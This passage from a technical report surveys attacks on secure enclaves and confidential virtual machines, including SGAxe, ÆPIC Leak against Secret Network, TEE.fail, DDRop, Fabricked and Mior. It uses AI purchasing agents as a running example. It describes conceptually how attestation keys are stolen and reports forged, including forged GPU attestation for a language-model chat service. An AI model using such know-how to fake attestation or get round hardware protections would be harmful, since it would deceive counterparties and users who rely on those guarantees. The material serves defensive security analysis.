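In 2020, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues presented SGAxe in *CacheOut*. SGAxe again extracted attestation keys from Intel's quoting enclave, and it was also a software attack by someone in control of the machine. It worked even though the machine had every available update and Intel's service classed it as trusted. A seller that followed Intel's advice exactly would therefore have accepted the machine's reports.

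To make the point, the researchers set up a Twitter bot that signed reports for anyone who asked, including people who didn't own an SGX machine. A later talk by van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, *CacheOut and SGAxe*, reported that the bot signed more than 100 reports within two hours. To prevent abuse, the researchers put the same developer identity on every report. Intel's service kept accepting the key for a month after the paper came out.

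Intel said in an advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2020) that SGAxe relied on a flaw that Intel had already fixed in microcode, and that the fix had been "distributed out to the ecosystem". But the researchers date the dedicated microcode update to June, the month they published SGAxe, and owners still had to install it. Intel also planned to invalidate all earlier attestation keys, but doing so immediately would have locked out honest users who were waiting for the update.

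The same talk describes how an attacker could have used a forged report against the messaging service Signal. Signal let users back up their contacts online, encrypted under a key that depended on a PIN and a random value. Many PINs have only four digits, so the system relied on enclaves to limit the number of guesses. Several enclaves held copies of the necessary data. Someone with a stolen attestation key could have passed off a fake enclave as a member of this group, received a copy, and guessed PINs without limit. The attacker would also have needed access to Signal's internal servers, which a dishonest employee or a government with a court order might have had.

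### How TCB recovery works

Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* sets out the current procedure for TCB recovery. Leaving out the differences between products, it works like this:

1. Intel announces the flaw and releases corrected microcode or other components.

2. The makers of computers and motherboards build the correction into a BIOS update, if it needs one. The BIOS is the software that starts a computer before its operating system. Operating systems can now load some corrections themselves.

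3. Whoever runs the machine installs the update. The machine's reports then show a higher version number.

4. Intel issues new certificates for the machines, along with new reference data that list which versions are current.

5. The relying party, or its verifier, downloads the reference data and compares them with the report. A machine without the correction comes out as "out of date".

6. The relying party decides whether to deal with that machine anyway.

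In the fourth and fifth steps, a relying party that uses the default settings gets Intel's new reference data twelve months late. Intel publishes the data on the day it announces a flaw, but a relying party has to request the "early" version to get it then. For example, Intel's round 21 fixed flaws in TDX on 10 February 2026. A wholesaler that keeps the default won't see machines without those fixes marked out of date until 10 February 2027.

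Intel intends the delay to give customers time to update and to let relying parties set their own policies based on how much risk they can bear. The furniture maker benefits because its agent can keep trading while its cloud provider schedules the update. But the wholesaler bears much of the risk, perhaps without knowing that the setting exists.

### Two months to get a patch

In the EPID years, the second step caused most of the problems. An SGX machine derived its keys before the operating system could load new microcode, so changing the machine's attestation status required a BIOS update.

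In *SoK*, better known as SGX.Fail, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured how long those updates took. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched for fixes to six SGX flaws announced between 2018 and 2020. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, and roughly 5,300 of them were the first to fix one of the flaws on a particular product.

For the typical manufacturer, half of the products had a fix within 52 days of the announcement. HP was fastest, at 25 days, and Lenovo slowest, at 125. These figures are optimistic because they leave out products that never got a fix, and they measure when an update became available, not when anyone installed it. Software makers are much faster. In earlier research the study cites, 78.8% of software flaws had a fix by the day they became public.

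The six flaws became public on five dates over about two and a half years. A careful owner who waited 52 days for each fix and installed it the day it came out would still have had a machine with a known, unfixed flaw for about 260 days, over a quarter of that period. Most owners are less careful, since BIOS updates are manual and a failed one can damage the motherboard.

Microsoft delivered half of the corrections through Windows within a week, so the delay came from the BIOS route rather than from distribution in general. Intel has since given DCAP machines a way to update their attestation status from the operating system. This should shorten the delay considerably for servers, although it can't speed up finding a fix. The Hacker News reports that Intel took 21 months to find one for CrossTalk, a flaw published alongside SGAxe that could expose an enclave's private key.

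### Why sellers accept machines marked out of date

Intel's EPID service could return "trusted", or report that the machine needed a change of settings or that the enclave's developer had to add protection in software. It could also return "group out of date", the most serious of these results, which meant that the machine had a known flaw and lacked the correction, though the relying party could still accept such a machine.

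CyberLink's video player, PowerDVD, was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a computer, and it used SGX to keep the discs' decryption keys from the computer's owner. Many of its customers just wanted to watch films and would have struggled with a BIOS update. Intel had also dropped SGX from its newer home processors, so customers couldn't solve the problem by buying a new computer.

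Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key from a machine that hadn't been patched against Foreshadow. CyberLink's server then sent the disc keys to a program running outside an enclave. The researchers used these keys to play a protected disc in a different player on a computer without SGX. Foreshadow had been public for years by then and a fix existed, but the attack still worked because CyberLink didn't require the fix.

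CyberLink's choice was understandable, because a stricter rule would have driven away paying customers, while the leaked keys mainly hurt the film studios. The wholesaler faces the same temptation with purchasing agents. If a fifth of its customers run on machines marked out of date, rejecting them means losing their orders immediately to prevent a fraud that may never happen. Unlike CyberLink, though, the wholesaler would lose its own plywood if it accepted a fraudulent order.

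### One secret for the whole network

Secret Network is a blockchain that lets people use smart contracts without publishing their data. It launched this feature in September 2020, and by early October 2022 its cryptocurrency was worth about $150 million in total. Users encrypted their messages to the network, and enclaves run by volunteers around the world decrypted them, ran the contracts and stored the encrypted results.

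These enclaves all had to read the same messages, so they all held the same secret, a 32-byte number called the consensus seed. The network derived its decryption keys from this seed and had never changed it. A new volunteer's machine had to provide an attestation report, which the existing machines checked. If it passed, they encrypted the seed so that only the new enclave could read it. The new machine stored its own copy and didn't have to pass attestation again.

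Operators who wanted to propose new blocks had to deposit at least about $35,100, which they could lose if they cheated. The deposit did not protect the seed, because an operator could run an ordinary node and receive the seed without one. The network allowed this so that other services could look up encrypted data.

The user dqs had written in a post on the network's forum, *Current state of Intel SGX remote attestation*, that Foreshadow seemed to break the whole idea of attestation, and had asked whether developers could check that a processor had a hardware fix. Someone replied that researchers hadn't been able to repeat Foreshadow on machines with the new microcode. This answered the question about Foreshadow, but the seed also had to stay secret if other flaws were found later.

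### ÆPIC Leak and the open window

The next important flaw was ÆPIC Leak, which could expose enclave data on some newer Intel processors. Buying processors from the two newest generations in the SGX.Fail survey would have avoided Foreshadow and the flaw behind SGAxe, but those were the only surveyed generations affected by ÆPIC Leak.

The dates below come mainly from the study's website, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*.

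| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The discoverers of ÆPIC Leak report it privately to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 1 October 2022 | The SGX.Fail researchers confirm that it affects Secret Network and alert the developers |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops admitting new machines |
| 2 November 2022 | It reopens to processor types without the flaw |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel carries out TCB recovery for some of the affected processors |
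| January 2023 | TCB recovery reaches popular SGX servers and desktops |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original date for TCB recovery |

For eight weeks after the announcement, anyone could buy an affected machine, join the network and receive the seed. Attack code was public, and affected computers were cheap and easy to find. Intel's service still classed unpatched machines as trusted, because Intel wanted to give manufacturers time to distribute the fix. Secret Network therefore admitted them even though, unlike CyberLink, it hadn't chosen to accept machines marked out of date. Intel originally planned to keep trusting unpatched machines until seven months after the flaw became public, which was fifteen months after Intel learned of it. It brought the date forward only after the SGX.Fail researchers had contacted it.

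The network was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak because some server processors were affected and because it admitted machines that weren't servers. Its community also had a reason to think it was safe, since its documentation required a feature found on Intel's server platforms and the original ÆPIC Leak research hadn't attacked any machine with that feature.

The researchers bought an affected machine, joined the network as an ordinary volunteer and recovered the seed. They decrypted only their own transactions, signed a message to prove they had held the key, then destroyed their copy.

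### What the seed exposed

With the seed, an attacker could read every private transaction made since the feature launched two years earlier. Van Schaik and colleagues considered mass financial surveillance the most serious danger, because the seed would reveal users' balances and complete payment histories. An attacker could also view the hidden contents of private digital collectibles, and could see pending trades and profit by trading first.

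The seed didn't let anyone create coins or take them from another user's account. Secret Network used proof of stake, rather than enclaves, to agree on which transactions were valid. Users' money was therefore safe even after the enclaves failed, except for assets whose value depended on a hidden password or key. Secret Network had correctly warned in its documentation that broken enclaves would compromise users' privacy but not the integrity of the ledger. It had also played down the risk by describing most attacks on enclaves as happening in research labs.

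Nobody knows whether anyone else recovered the seed. The developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. That figure includes honest volunteers with affected computers and leaves out any attacker who kept out of the network's records. A vulnerable machine that had already received the seed kept an encrypted copy, so its owner didn't have to extract the seed by October and could do so months later, without contacting the network.

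### Freezing the door and changing the lock

Secret Network's developers halted registration three days after the researchers confirmed the problem. They cancelled their own credentials with Intel's attestation service, so no new machine could get the report it needed to register. EPID reports hid which chip had signed them, but they included a number for the chip's group that identified its processor type and microcode version. When the developers reopened registration, they used this number to refuse the vulnerable combinations.

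The network then switched to a new seed, and operators deleted the old one. This protected later transactions but not earlier ones, such as a salary paid through the network in 2021, because a blockchain's records are public and anyone may have saved the encrypted data.

Changing the seed regularly would have limited the damage. If the network had replaced it every month and made the enclaves delete the old ones, a machine that joined in September 2022 could have exposed about a month of messages instead of two years' worth. Secret Network's original design made the seed difficult to change, so nobody had prepared to do it. Its machines still shared a single seed when researchers attacked its test network in 2025.

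### The weakest machine on the list

A secret that every enclave holds is only as safe as the weakest machine admitted. Suppose each machine in a network has an independent chance q of leaking the secret in a given year. The chance that at least one of n machines leaks it is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Adding machines makes a blockchain harder to shut down, but it also makes a secret they all share easier to steal. If each machine independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one of 100 machines leaks it is 63%.

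This calculation still understates the risk to an open network because it assumes that leaks affect machines at random. An attacker can study the list of accepted processors, pick the one with the worst flaw and join with it. The network is then exposed even if the other 99 machines are sound.

This matters for any agent that keeps copies of its key on several machines in case one fails. Suppose a company runs purchasing agents for ten furniture makers, each with £5,000 in its wallet, and derives all ten wallet keys from one seed that its enclaves share. One vulnerable enclave would put £50,000 at risk. Unlike Secret Network's users, these customers would lose their money as well as their privacy. If each agent's key existed only in its own enclave, breaking into one enclave would expose £5,000, but a power cut could lock up that agent's money for good.

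To limit the damage without giving up enclaves, van Schaik and colleagues recommend that developers use many keys in place of one master key, admit machines by invitation, and prepare a recovery plan before the next flaw appears. They also suggest on their website that a network could stop registration automatically as soon as someone announces a new attack. For purchasing agents, this would mean turning away new machines for weeks at a time, perhaps more than once a year. It also wouldn't stop an attacker whose machine had already joined, or one who knew about the flaw before the announcement.

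## Attacks on the memory bus, 2024 to 2026

Intel eventually fixed Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak, and a careful relying party could then reject any machine without the fixes. Relying parties can't do the same for most of the attacks that researchers have published since 2024 on the memory bus, the wires between a processor and its memory. These attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that Intel has ruled out a microcode fix. A vulnerable machine therefore stays vulnerable for as long as anyone uses it, and its attestation reports still show it as up to date.

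### What server enclaves gave up for size

An enclave's program and data don't fit inside the processor, so most of them sit in separate memory modules. The processor encrypts what it writes to these modules and decrypts what it reads back, so anyone who taps the wires between them should see only encrypted data.

Intel's first SGX chips, made for home computers, encrypted the same data differently on every write and could detect when someone had altered the memory or put back an old copy. They protected only a small amount of memory. Chuang and colleagues give the limit as 512 MB, while Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, gives 256 MB. Intel's later server processors can protect 1 TB, but with weaker encryption. AMD's SEV-SNP has the same weaknesses.

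In simplified form, the two methods are:

First SGX chips: ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, version number, data)

Server enclaves: ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

The version number changes with every write. Without it, the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext unless the key changes (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

Suppose the plywood agent stores its latest decision, "order" or "wait", in the same place every hour. Someone watching the wires sees one of two encrypted values and can't decrypt either. But if the wholesaler receives an order just after one of them appears, the watcher knows what that value means and can read every later decision. Cryptographic keys can leak in a similar way, because a program that signs something performs a long series of steps that depend on the key.

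Version numbers also provide freshness, the guarantee that the processor is reading the latest value written. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. Suppose the agent has £5,000, promises £4,800 to the wholesaler and records that £200 is left. If someone stops that change from reaching the memory, the agent will read £5,000 again and may promise the same money to a second seller. The old figure still decrypts correctly, so without version numbers the processor cannot detect that it is out of date.

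Version numbers take up memory and slow down reads. If each 64-byte block had an 8-byte version number, 512 MB of data would need 64 MB of version numbers, and 1 TB would need 128 GB. That is far more than a processor can hold, so most of the numbers would have to be stored in the same exposed memory as the data. The processor would then need further version numbers to protect them, and a single read of the agent's data could require several extra reads. Goodin reports that the older kind of encryption would seriously reduce performance at this scale.

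In return, customers got enclaves big enough for whole virtual machines. An AI model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, far more than the memory that the first SGX chips protected. The trade was sensible for running agents as long as no attacker could physically reach the memory bus.

### Five attacks and what they cost

Four of the five attacks below use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Current servers use two generations of memory, DDR4 and the newer DDR5.

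| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Published cost | Result | Could the attacker forge reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP, and Intel to a lesser extent | A chance to tamper with a memory module | Under $10 | Access to encrypted memory, and backdoors in confidential virtual machines | Yes, on AMD |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Access to the motherboard, plus control of the server's software | About $50 | Theft, corruption and replay of protected data | Yes, on AMD |
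| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Access to the server | Under $1,000 | Theft of a signing key in under 45 minutes | Yes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5; NVIDIA indirectly | Access to the server, plus control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Theft of Intel attestation keys, and of a program's signing keys on AMD | Yes, on Intel |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software | Under $200 | Protected machines keep using old data; on TDX, the attacker can also read and change memory | Yes, on TDX |

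These costs cover only equipment, not the researchers' time, which would have cost far more. Even so, they undermine a common defence of enclaves. Chuang and colleagues note that projects relying on enclaves often dismissed such attacks as expensive laboratory work, and earlier research had put the price of equipment for watching a memory bus at about $170,000.

BadRAM is the only one of these attacks that has a fix. The researchers changed the information that a memory module reports about itself to the processor. According to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, they could then fake attestation reports and put backdoors into any virtual machine protected by SEV. heise online's *BadRAM* adds that the problem also affected Intel processors in principle, but gave attackers fewer options there. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP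 with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware fixes for third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors and recommends memory modules that lock the information they report.

Battering RAM soon got around the fix, using an interposer that behaves normally when the server starts and turns malicious later. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both attacks, says the newer one works despite the software fixes for BadRAM because the weakness is in the hardware. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that neither software nor firmware updates can patch it. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD said it planned no mitigation this time, because an attack by someone with access to the motherboard was outside its threat model.

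WireTap's researchers forged SGX reports that passed Intel's standard verification software, and demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks, including Secret Network's test network. They advised such networks to restrict who can join as a trusted machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes this advice as an argument against open networks of enclaves altogether.

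### TEE.fail and the fully updated machine

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4 systems, so for a few weeks a relying party could have avoided them by requiring newer servers. Then, in October 2025, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, which works on DDR5 and affects Intel's TDX as well as SGX. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6 among the platforms the research covers.

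The researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's system can give. The key let them approve their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without an enclave. They forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed as "UpToDate". *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the time needed for the attack as about 15 minutes.

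Intel could revoke the stolen key, but if the furniture maker took it from its own server, nobody else would know to report the theft.

On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from an ordinary cryptographic program inside a confidential virtual machine, but they didn't extract attestation keys. The program's code was protected against timing leaks, and the processor's Ciphertext Hiding feature, which stops the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted memory, was switched on, but neither defense stopped someone monitoring the memory bus. The plywood agent signs its orders with a key held in the same kind of virtual machine, so a host with this access might be able to sign orders in the agent's name even if every attestation report were genuine.

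### BuilderNet and a borrowed graphics processor

Chuang and colleagues tested their stolen Intel key on systems in use, including BuilderNet. BuilderNet is part of the Ethereum blockchain, which adds transactions in batches called blocks. Whoever assembles a block can see trades before they happen and could front-run a large customer, buying first and then selling at the higher price. BuilderNet runs its block-building software in TDX so that the operators can't read customers' orders, and it handles millions of dollars a month.

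The researchers showed that a malicious operator with a stolen attestation key could join BuilderNet and obtain its configuration secrets. Goodin writes that these secrets would let the operator decrypt private orders, front-run them undetected, and reach the wallet BuilderNet uses to pay Ethereum's validators.

Flashbots, the research group behind BuilderNet and one of the developers of TEE_HEE, replied that the attacks don't apply to the live system because the researchers had used a separate copy in a laboratory. The real network admits only operators that run in approved clouds, and it checks their network addresses as well as their attestation reports. That is a good answer for BuilderNet's current customers, but it means that the network relies on a list of approved operators and the security of a few data centres as well as the chip. Flashbots eventually wants to let anyone join. Because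 a report alone isn't enough, it is working on ways to prove that a machine sits in an approved data centre.

For the second demonstration, the researchers used dstack, Phala's toolkit for running ordinary programs in TDX. They ran a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model without enclave protection, and both still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They didn't have to break the graphics processor, because NVIDIA's system relies on a confidential virtual machine, whose report they could now forge. They presented a report from another computer's graphics processor as their own.

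The operator of that chat service could read a customer's entire conversation while the customer believed it was private. The same trick undermines PAL\*M's evidence about which model wrote an order, because the prototype relies on TDX and an NVIDIA processor.

### DDRop and the genuine report with a false measurement

TEE.fail's equipment only read traffic on the memory bus. It was bulky and slowed the memory down, which an alert operator might notice. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, runs at full speed and changes the memory's contents. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

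DDRop exploits the lack of freshness protection by dropping selected writes, so the processor keeps reading old data as if they were new. De Meulemeester and colleagues put the equipment's cost at $159 per device in a batch of ten. The attacker installs it in minutes, then does everything else in software.

On TDX, the researchers used this to gain control over protected memory. Under logical integrity, the default of Intel's two levels of memory protection for TDX, they could switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory unencrypted and then restore its original state. The virtual machine kept running, and its attestation status did not change.

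The stronger level, called cryptographic integrity, prevents this attack on other people's machines, but it doesn't stop attackers from changing the measurement of a virtual machine they started themselves. Suppose the furniture maker publishes an agent with a £5,000 limit and runs a different one with no limit on its own server. With DDRop, it could replace the second agent's measurement with that of the published code. The wholesaler's checks of the signature, certificates, nonce and patch level would all pass, because a genuine chip signed the report itself with a key that never left it.

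This makes the forgery harder to remedy than one made with a stolen key. Intel could revoke a key stolen with TEE.fail, and the thief would have to extract another. A DDRop attack leaves no stolen key to revoke, so the wholesaler would have to find out which machine produced the forgery and refuse to deal with it.

DDRop also gets around the main countermeasure that researchers proposed for TEE.fail, in which programs mix changing values into their secrets before storing them so that the same ciphertext never appears twice. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this is likely to be expensive. The countermeasure hides patterns from someone reading the bus, but it does not help the processor detect a missing write.

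### The vendors' case

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it doesn't plan any mitigation for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. It told Goodin that SEV-SNP can help against someone who removes memory modules and reads them elsewhere, but not against someone who tampers with the bus while a virtual machine is running. AMD points to the other layers of security in a modern data centre as protection against such tampering.

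Intel likewise said TEE.fail didn't change its position on physical attacks. Its spokesman told Goodin that full protection would involve "significant trade-offs to Total Cost of Ownership" and that the company was still looking for a better balance. Kovacs reported that Intel responded to Battering RAM by saying an encryption feature in some Xeon processors could add protection, and by urging customers to secure their machines physically.

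NVIDIA responded to TEE.fail that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to its graphics processors. The appeal to TDX isn't very reassuring, since TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's checks by forging TDX reports.

The DDRop team told Intel and AMD about its findings before publishing them. Both companies had already disclaimed attacks of this kind. AMD's 2025 statement to Goodin specifically excluded interposer attacks on memory integrity, and Intel's TDX paper excluded physical replay.

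So the vendors' technical documents were accurate. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the product, goes further, arguing that TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks from the threat model. On this view, defeating the product with an interposer doesn't show that it failed, because it was never meant to withstand one. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory.

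But customers have often heard otherwise. Goodin quotes NVIDIA's claim that its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and a post in which the AI company Anthropic says enclaves include protections against physical attacks. He counted more than a dozen other organisations that gave confusing, misleading or false assurances. Chip makers also recommend enclaves for servers in remote places, where break-ins are among the main dangers.

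Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the vendors' defence. He accepts that the attacks need physical access, but writes that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". One of his readers, Rob Stubbs, replied that enclaves are mainly useful against malicious software on the same machine. Stubbs argued that a whole computer would need the kind of tamper protection found in the sealed devices that hold banks' cryptographic keys to resist physical attacks.

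Stubbs is right about the engineering, and his version of the product is still useful. An enclave that stops a hacked hypervisor from reading the agent's key removes a common danger, even if it doesn't stop a technician with a circuit board. But Schneier is closer to what an agent's trading partners need. They want evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the machine's operator, who can usually open the case.

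### Ways into a guarded data centre

De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, supply-chain tampering, and legal compulsion as ways to gain physical access to a server in someone else's building. How much each matters depends on what the agent is protecting.

An insider could be a technician or contractor who works on the racks. Large cloud companies make insider attacks difficult. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and notes that an attack with an interposer leaves a chain of people who know about it. But the equipment has become easier to hide. One of the TEE.fail devices fits into a 17-inch briefcase, and DDRop's attacker needs only one visit.

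Someone could also plant an interposer or swap in an altered memory module before the server reaches the data centre. *AMD SEV-SNP* says that customers must trust whoever hosts the running hardware not to attack it physically, but needn't trust technicians who handle it while it is switched off. That distinction is a weak point in the usual description of the threat model, because a device that a technician installs while the server is off will still be there when the server is running.

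Governments are the hardest to keep out, because they can order a cloud company to let them in. KU Leuven cites the large-scale surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed as an example. A US national security letter can demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 such letters in 2023. But an investigator with that power may not need an interposer, because a cloud company already controls the network and much of the software around an enclave and could be made to help in ways that are harder to notice. Goodin notes that it isn't clear whether a court could force a provider to attack its own enclaves.

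None of this is a serious worry for the plywood agent, because nobody would bribe a data-centre technician or intercept a shipment of servers to steal £5,000. These routes matter much more for an agent that manages a large fund, or for a seed that protects thousands of wallets.

### When the owner of the agent owns the machine

If the furniture maker runs the agent in its own back office, it doesn't need an insider, a corrupt supplier or a court order to get physical access to the server. Goodin points out that people who attack their own servers also don't have to hide their equipment, so they can use larger and more convenient tools.

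A rough calculation shows how much this changes. An attack pays if:

gain > equipment and labour + (chance of getting caught × penalty)

Suppose the equipment costs £150 and a specialist charges £3,000 to use it. A technician at a cloud company has a 10% chance of getting caught, and would then lose £200,000 in earnings and legal costs. The technician's expected cost is £23,150, so stealing the agent's £5,000 isn't worthwhile. If nobody can catch the furniture maker, its cost is £3,150 and it gains £1,850. It can also reuse the equipment.

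The owner can sometimes be caught. If the furniture maker takes back money that its agent had promised to the wholesaler, the wholesaler will notice, and it can sue if it knows who the furniture maker is and where to find it. In that case, the contract protects the wholesaler better than the chip does. The chip matters most when the buyer is a stranger, but a stranger with a server at home also has the least to fear from breaking a promise.

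Under the NDAI proposal for selling secret inventions, a wholesaler that owned the server could copy the invention and let the talks fail, leaving no sign of the theft.

Vendors designed server enclaves for data centres and rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, but many applications use these enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues see this as the central mismatch. Some open networks admit any machine, anywhere in the world, that presents a valid attestation report.

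*Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation report contains no evidence that the site hosting the hardware physically prevents these attacks. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that users can't rule out that the hardware is in "an attacker's basement".

*Attestable Audit* (2026) considers a service in which enclaves check a developer's private software and certify the result. A developer who ran that service could forge certificates, and a malicious host could steal the developer's software. The paper therefore recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a large cloud provider. For a plywood order, that would mean running the agent on a machine that neither the furniture maker nor the wholesaler can physically access. After WireTap, Secret Network similarly stopped accepting new machines and limited the network to a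 list of operators it already knew.

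## Software-only breaks of confidential virtual machines, 2025 and 2026

A guarded data centre keeps strangers with interposers away from the plywood agent, but the cloud company's own software still runs underneath the agent. Since October 2025, researchers have published several attacks in which a malicious host breaks AMD's SEV-SNP without tampering with the memory modules. AMD can't dismiss these attacks as out of scope, as it did with TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a malicious host. It has released or scheduled fixes for all six attacks in the table.

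| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Reads data? | Alters data or execution? | Forges reports? | AMD processor designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (October 2025) | Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Zen 3, 4 and 5 affected |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Hypervisor, on a machine whose cores each run two threads | Recovered a private key | Yes | Not shown | Several, including Zen 5 |
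| Fabricked (April 2026) | Hypervisor and BIOS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Zen 5, with fixes for Zen 3 and 4 as well |
| BreakFAST (May 2026) | Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tested on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 model |
| Mior (November 2026) | Hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tested on one Zen 5 chip |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Hypervisor | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | EPYC server processors |

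### The table that keeps the host out

SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table, which records each memory page's owner and permitted access. If the hypervisor tries to write to a page that belongs to the plywood agent, the hardware checks the table and blocks the write. The table also protects its own memory, but only after it has been filled in. AMD assigns that step to the Platform Security Processor, a small separate processor on the chip that runs firmware signed by AMD. The same processor measures virtual machines at launch and signs their attestation reports.

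Schlüter and Shinde (2025) attacked this start-up phase in *RMPocalypse*. They found a short gap during which the main processor cores could still write to the unfinished table. Their *RMPocalypse* website reports that overwriting eight bytes was enough to compromise the whole table. In a later talk, Schlüter (2026) listed results including faked attestation, code injected into a virtual machine, and debug mode switched on in machines that should not allow it.

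Debug mode is a developer's tool that lets the host have the security processor decrypt a virtual machine's memory. The owner normally turns it off before launch, and the attestation report records that choice. A host that can turn it back on afterwards can copy the plywood agent's private key while the seller still holds a report showing that debugging was off.

Server maker Thomas-Krenn's notice, *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, dates AMD's bulletin on the flaw to 13 October 2025 and lists Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers as affected. According to The Hacker News (2025), ETH Zurich, where both researchers work, warned that attackers could exploit the flaw remotely.

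### Routes that the host can change

Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior exploit three different flaws with a common cause. A modern server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by an internal network, which AMD calls the Infinity Fabric. This network routes some requests to memory and others to devices such as graphics cards. The BIOS and the hypervisor configure parts of it, because the right routes depend on what is plugged into the motherboard.

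That arrangement is harmless on an ordinary server, whose users already trust the BIOS and the hypervisor. SEV-SNP treats both as possible attackers. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that SEV-SNP still lets them change some of the routes, even though the security processor relies on its writes reaching their intended destinations.

The Fabricked attack stops the security processor's writes from reaching the Reverse Map Table, so the table starts without its protections. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde used this in *FABRICKED* to read and change a virtual machine's memory and to forge attestation reports. They needed control of the BIOS as well as the hypervisor. SEV-SNP doesn't verify the BIOS, so a seller can't tell from a report whether the host has modified it.

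In BreakFAST, the writes go to internal control components that the hypervisor isn't allowed to change, so the host in effect gains the security processor's privileges. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) demonstrates two attacks, forging an attestation report and enabling debug mode. They took between 1 and 25 milliseconds, succeeded every time and required no knowledge of the victim's software. BreakFAST is the most worrying of the three for a company that rents its machine because it requires control of only the hypervisor, which a rogue administrator or an intruder might have without being able to replace the BIOS.

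Mior sends the writes to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The researchers believe that the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card can return the values it expects. Start-up therefore finishes without an error even though part of the real table is still empty.

*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a fourth attack of this family, which makes the security processor use out-of-date copies of memory. Schlüter and Shinde tested it on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 model. More attacks will probably follow, because the network's settings are spread over dozens of components and, according to the overview, nobody can exhaustively test or formally verify them all at this scale. Giersfeld and colleagues call their own narrower fixes a stop-gap and recommend changes to the architecture as well. Mior still worked after AMD had fixed Fabricked, which supports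 their view.

### A thousand successes on one chip

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes the Mior tests. The researchers enabled debugging on a confidential virtual machine whose owner had disabled it, then read and wrote its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless image. As with DDRop, the wholesaler could then be dealing with a different agent from the one in the report. Both attacks also worked with AMD's optional Ciphertext Hiding feature switched on.

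With no failures in 1,000 attempts, the true failure rate on that setup is probably below 0.3%. But every attempt ran on a single EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor, in a laboratory, with a BIOS the researchers had modified. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but didn't test them, because they had no machine of either type whose BIOS they could change. The attempts measured how reliably the attack reads and writes memory, not how often a forged report would succeed.

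The need for BIOS control and an extra device rules out many intruders, but not the cloud company or a furniture maker that runs the agent in its own back office. Such an owner no longer needs an interposer to cheat a seller, and a graphics card in a server is much less suspicious than an interposer.

### Two attacks that leave the report genuine

StackWarp and Skyfall have other causes, and neither team showed a forged report. They still matter to the wholesaler because a host that steals the agent's signing key doesn't need to forge a report.

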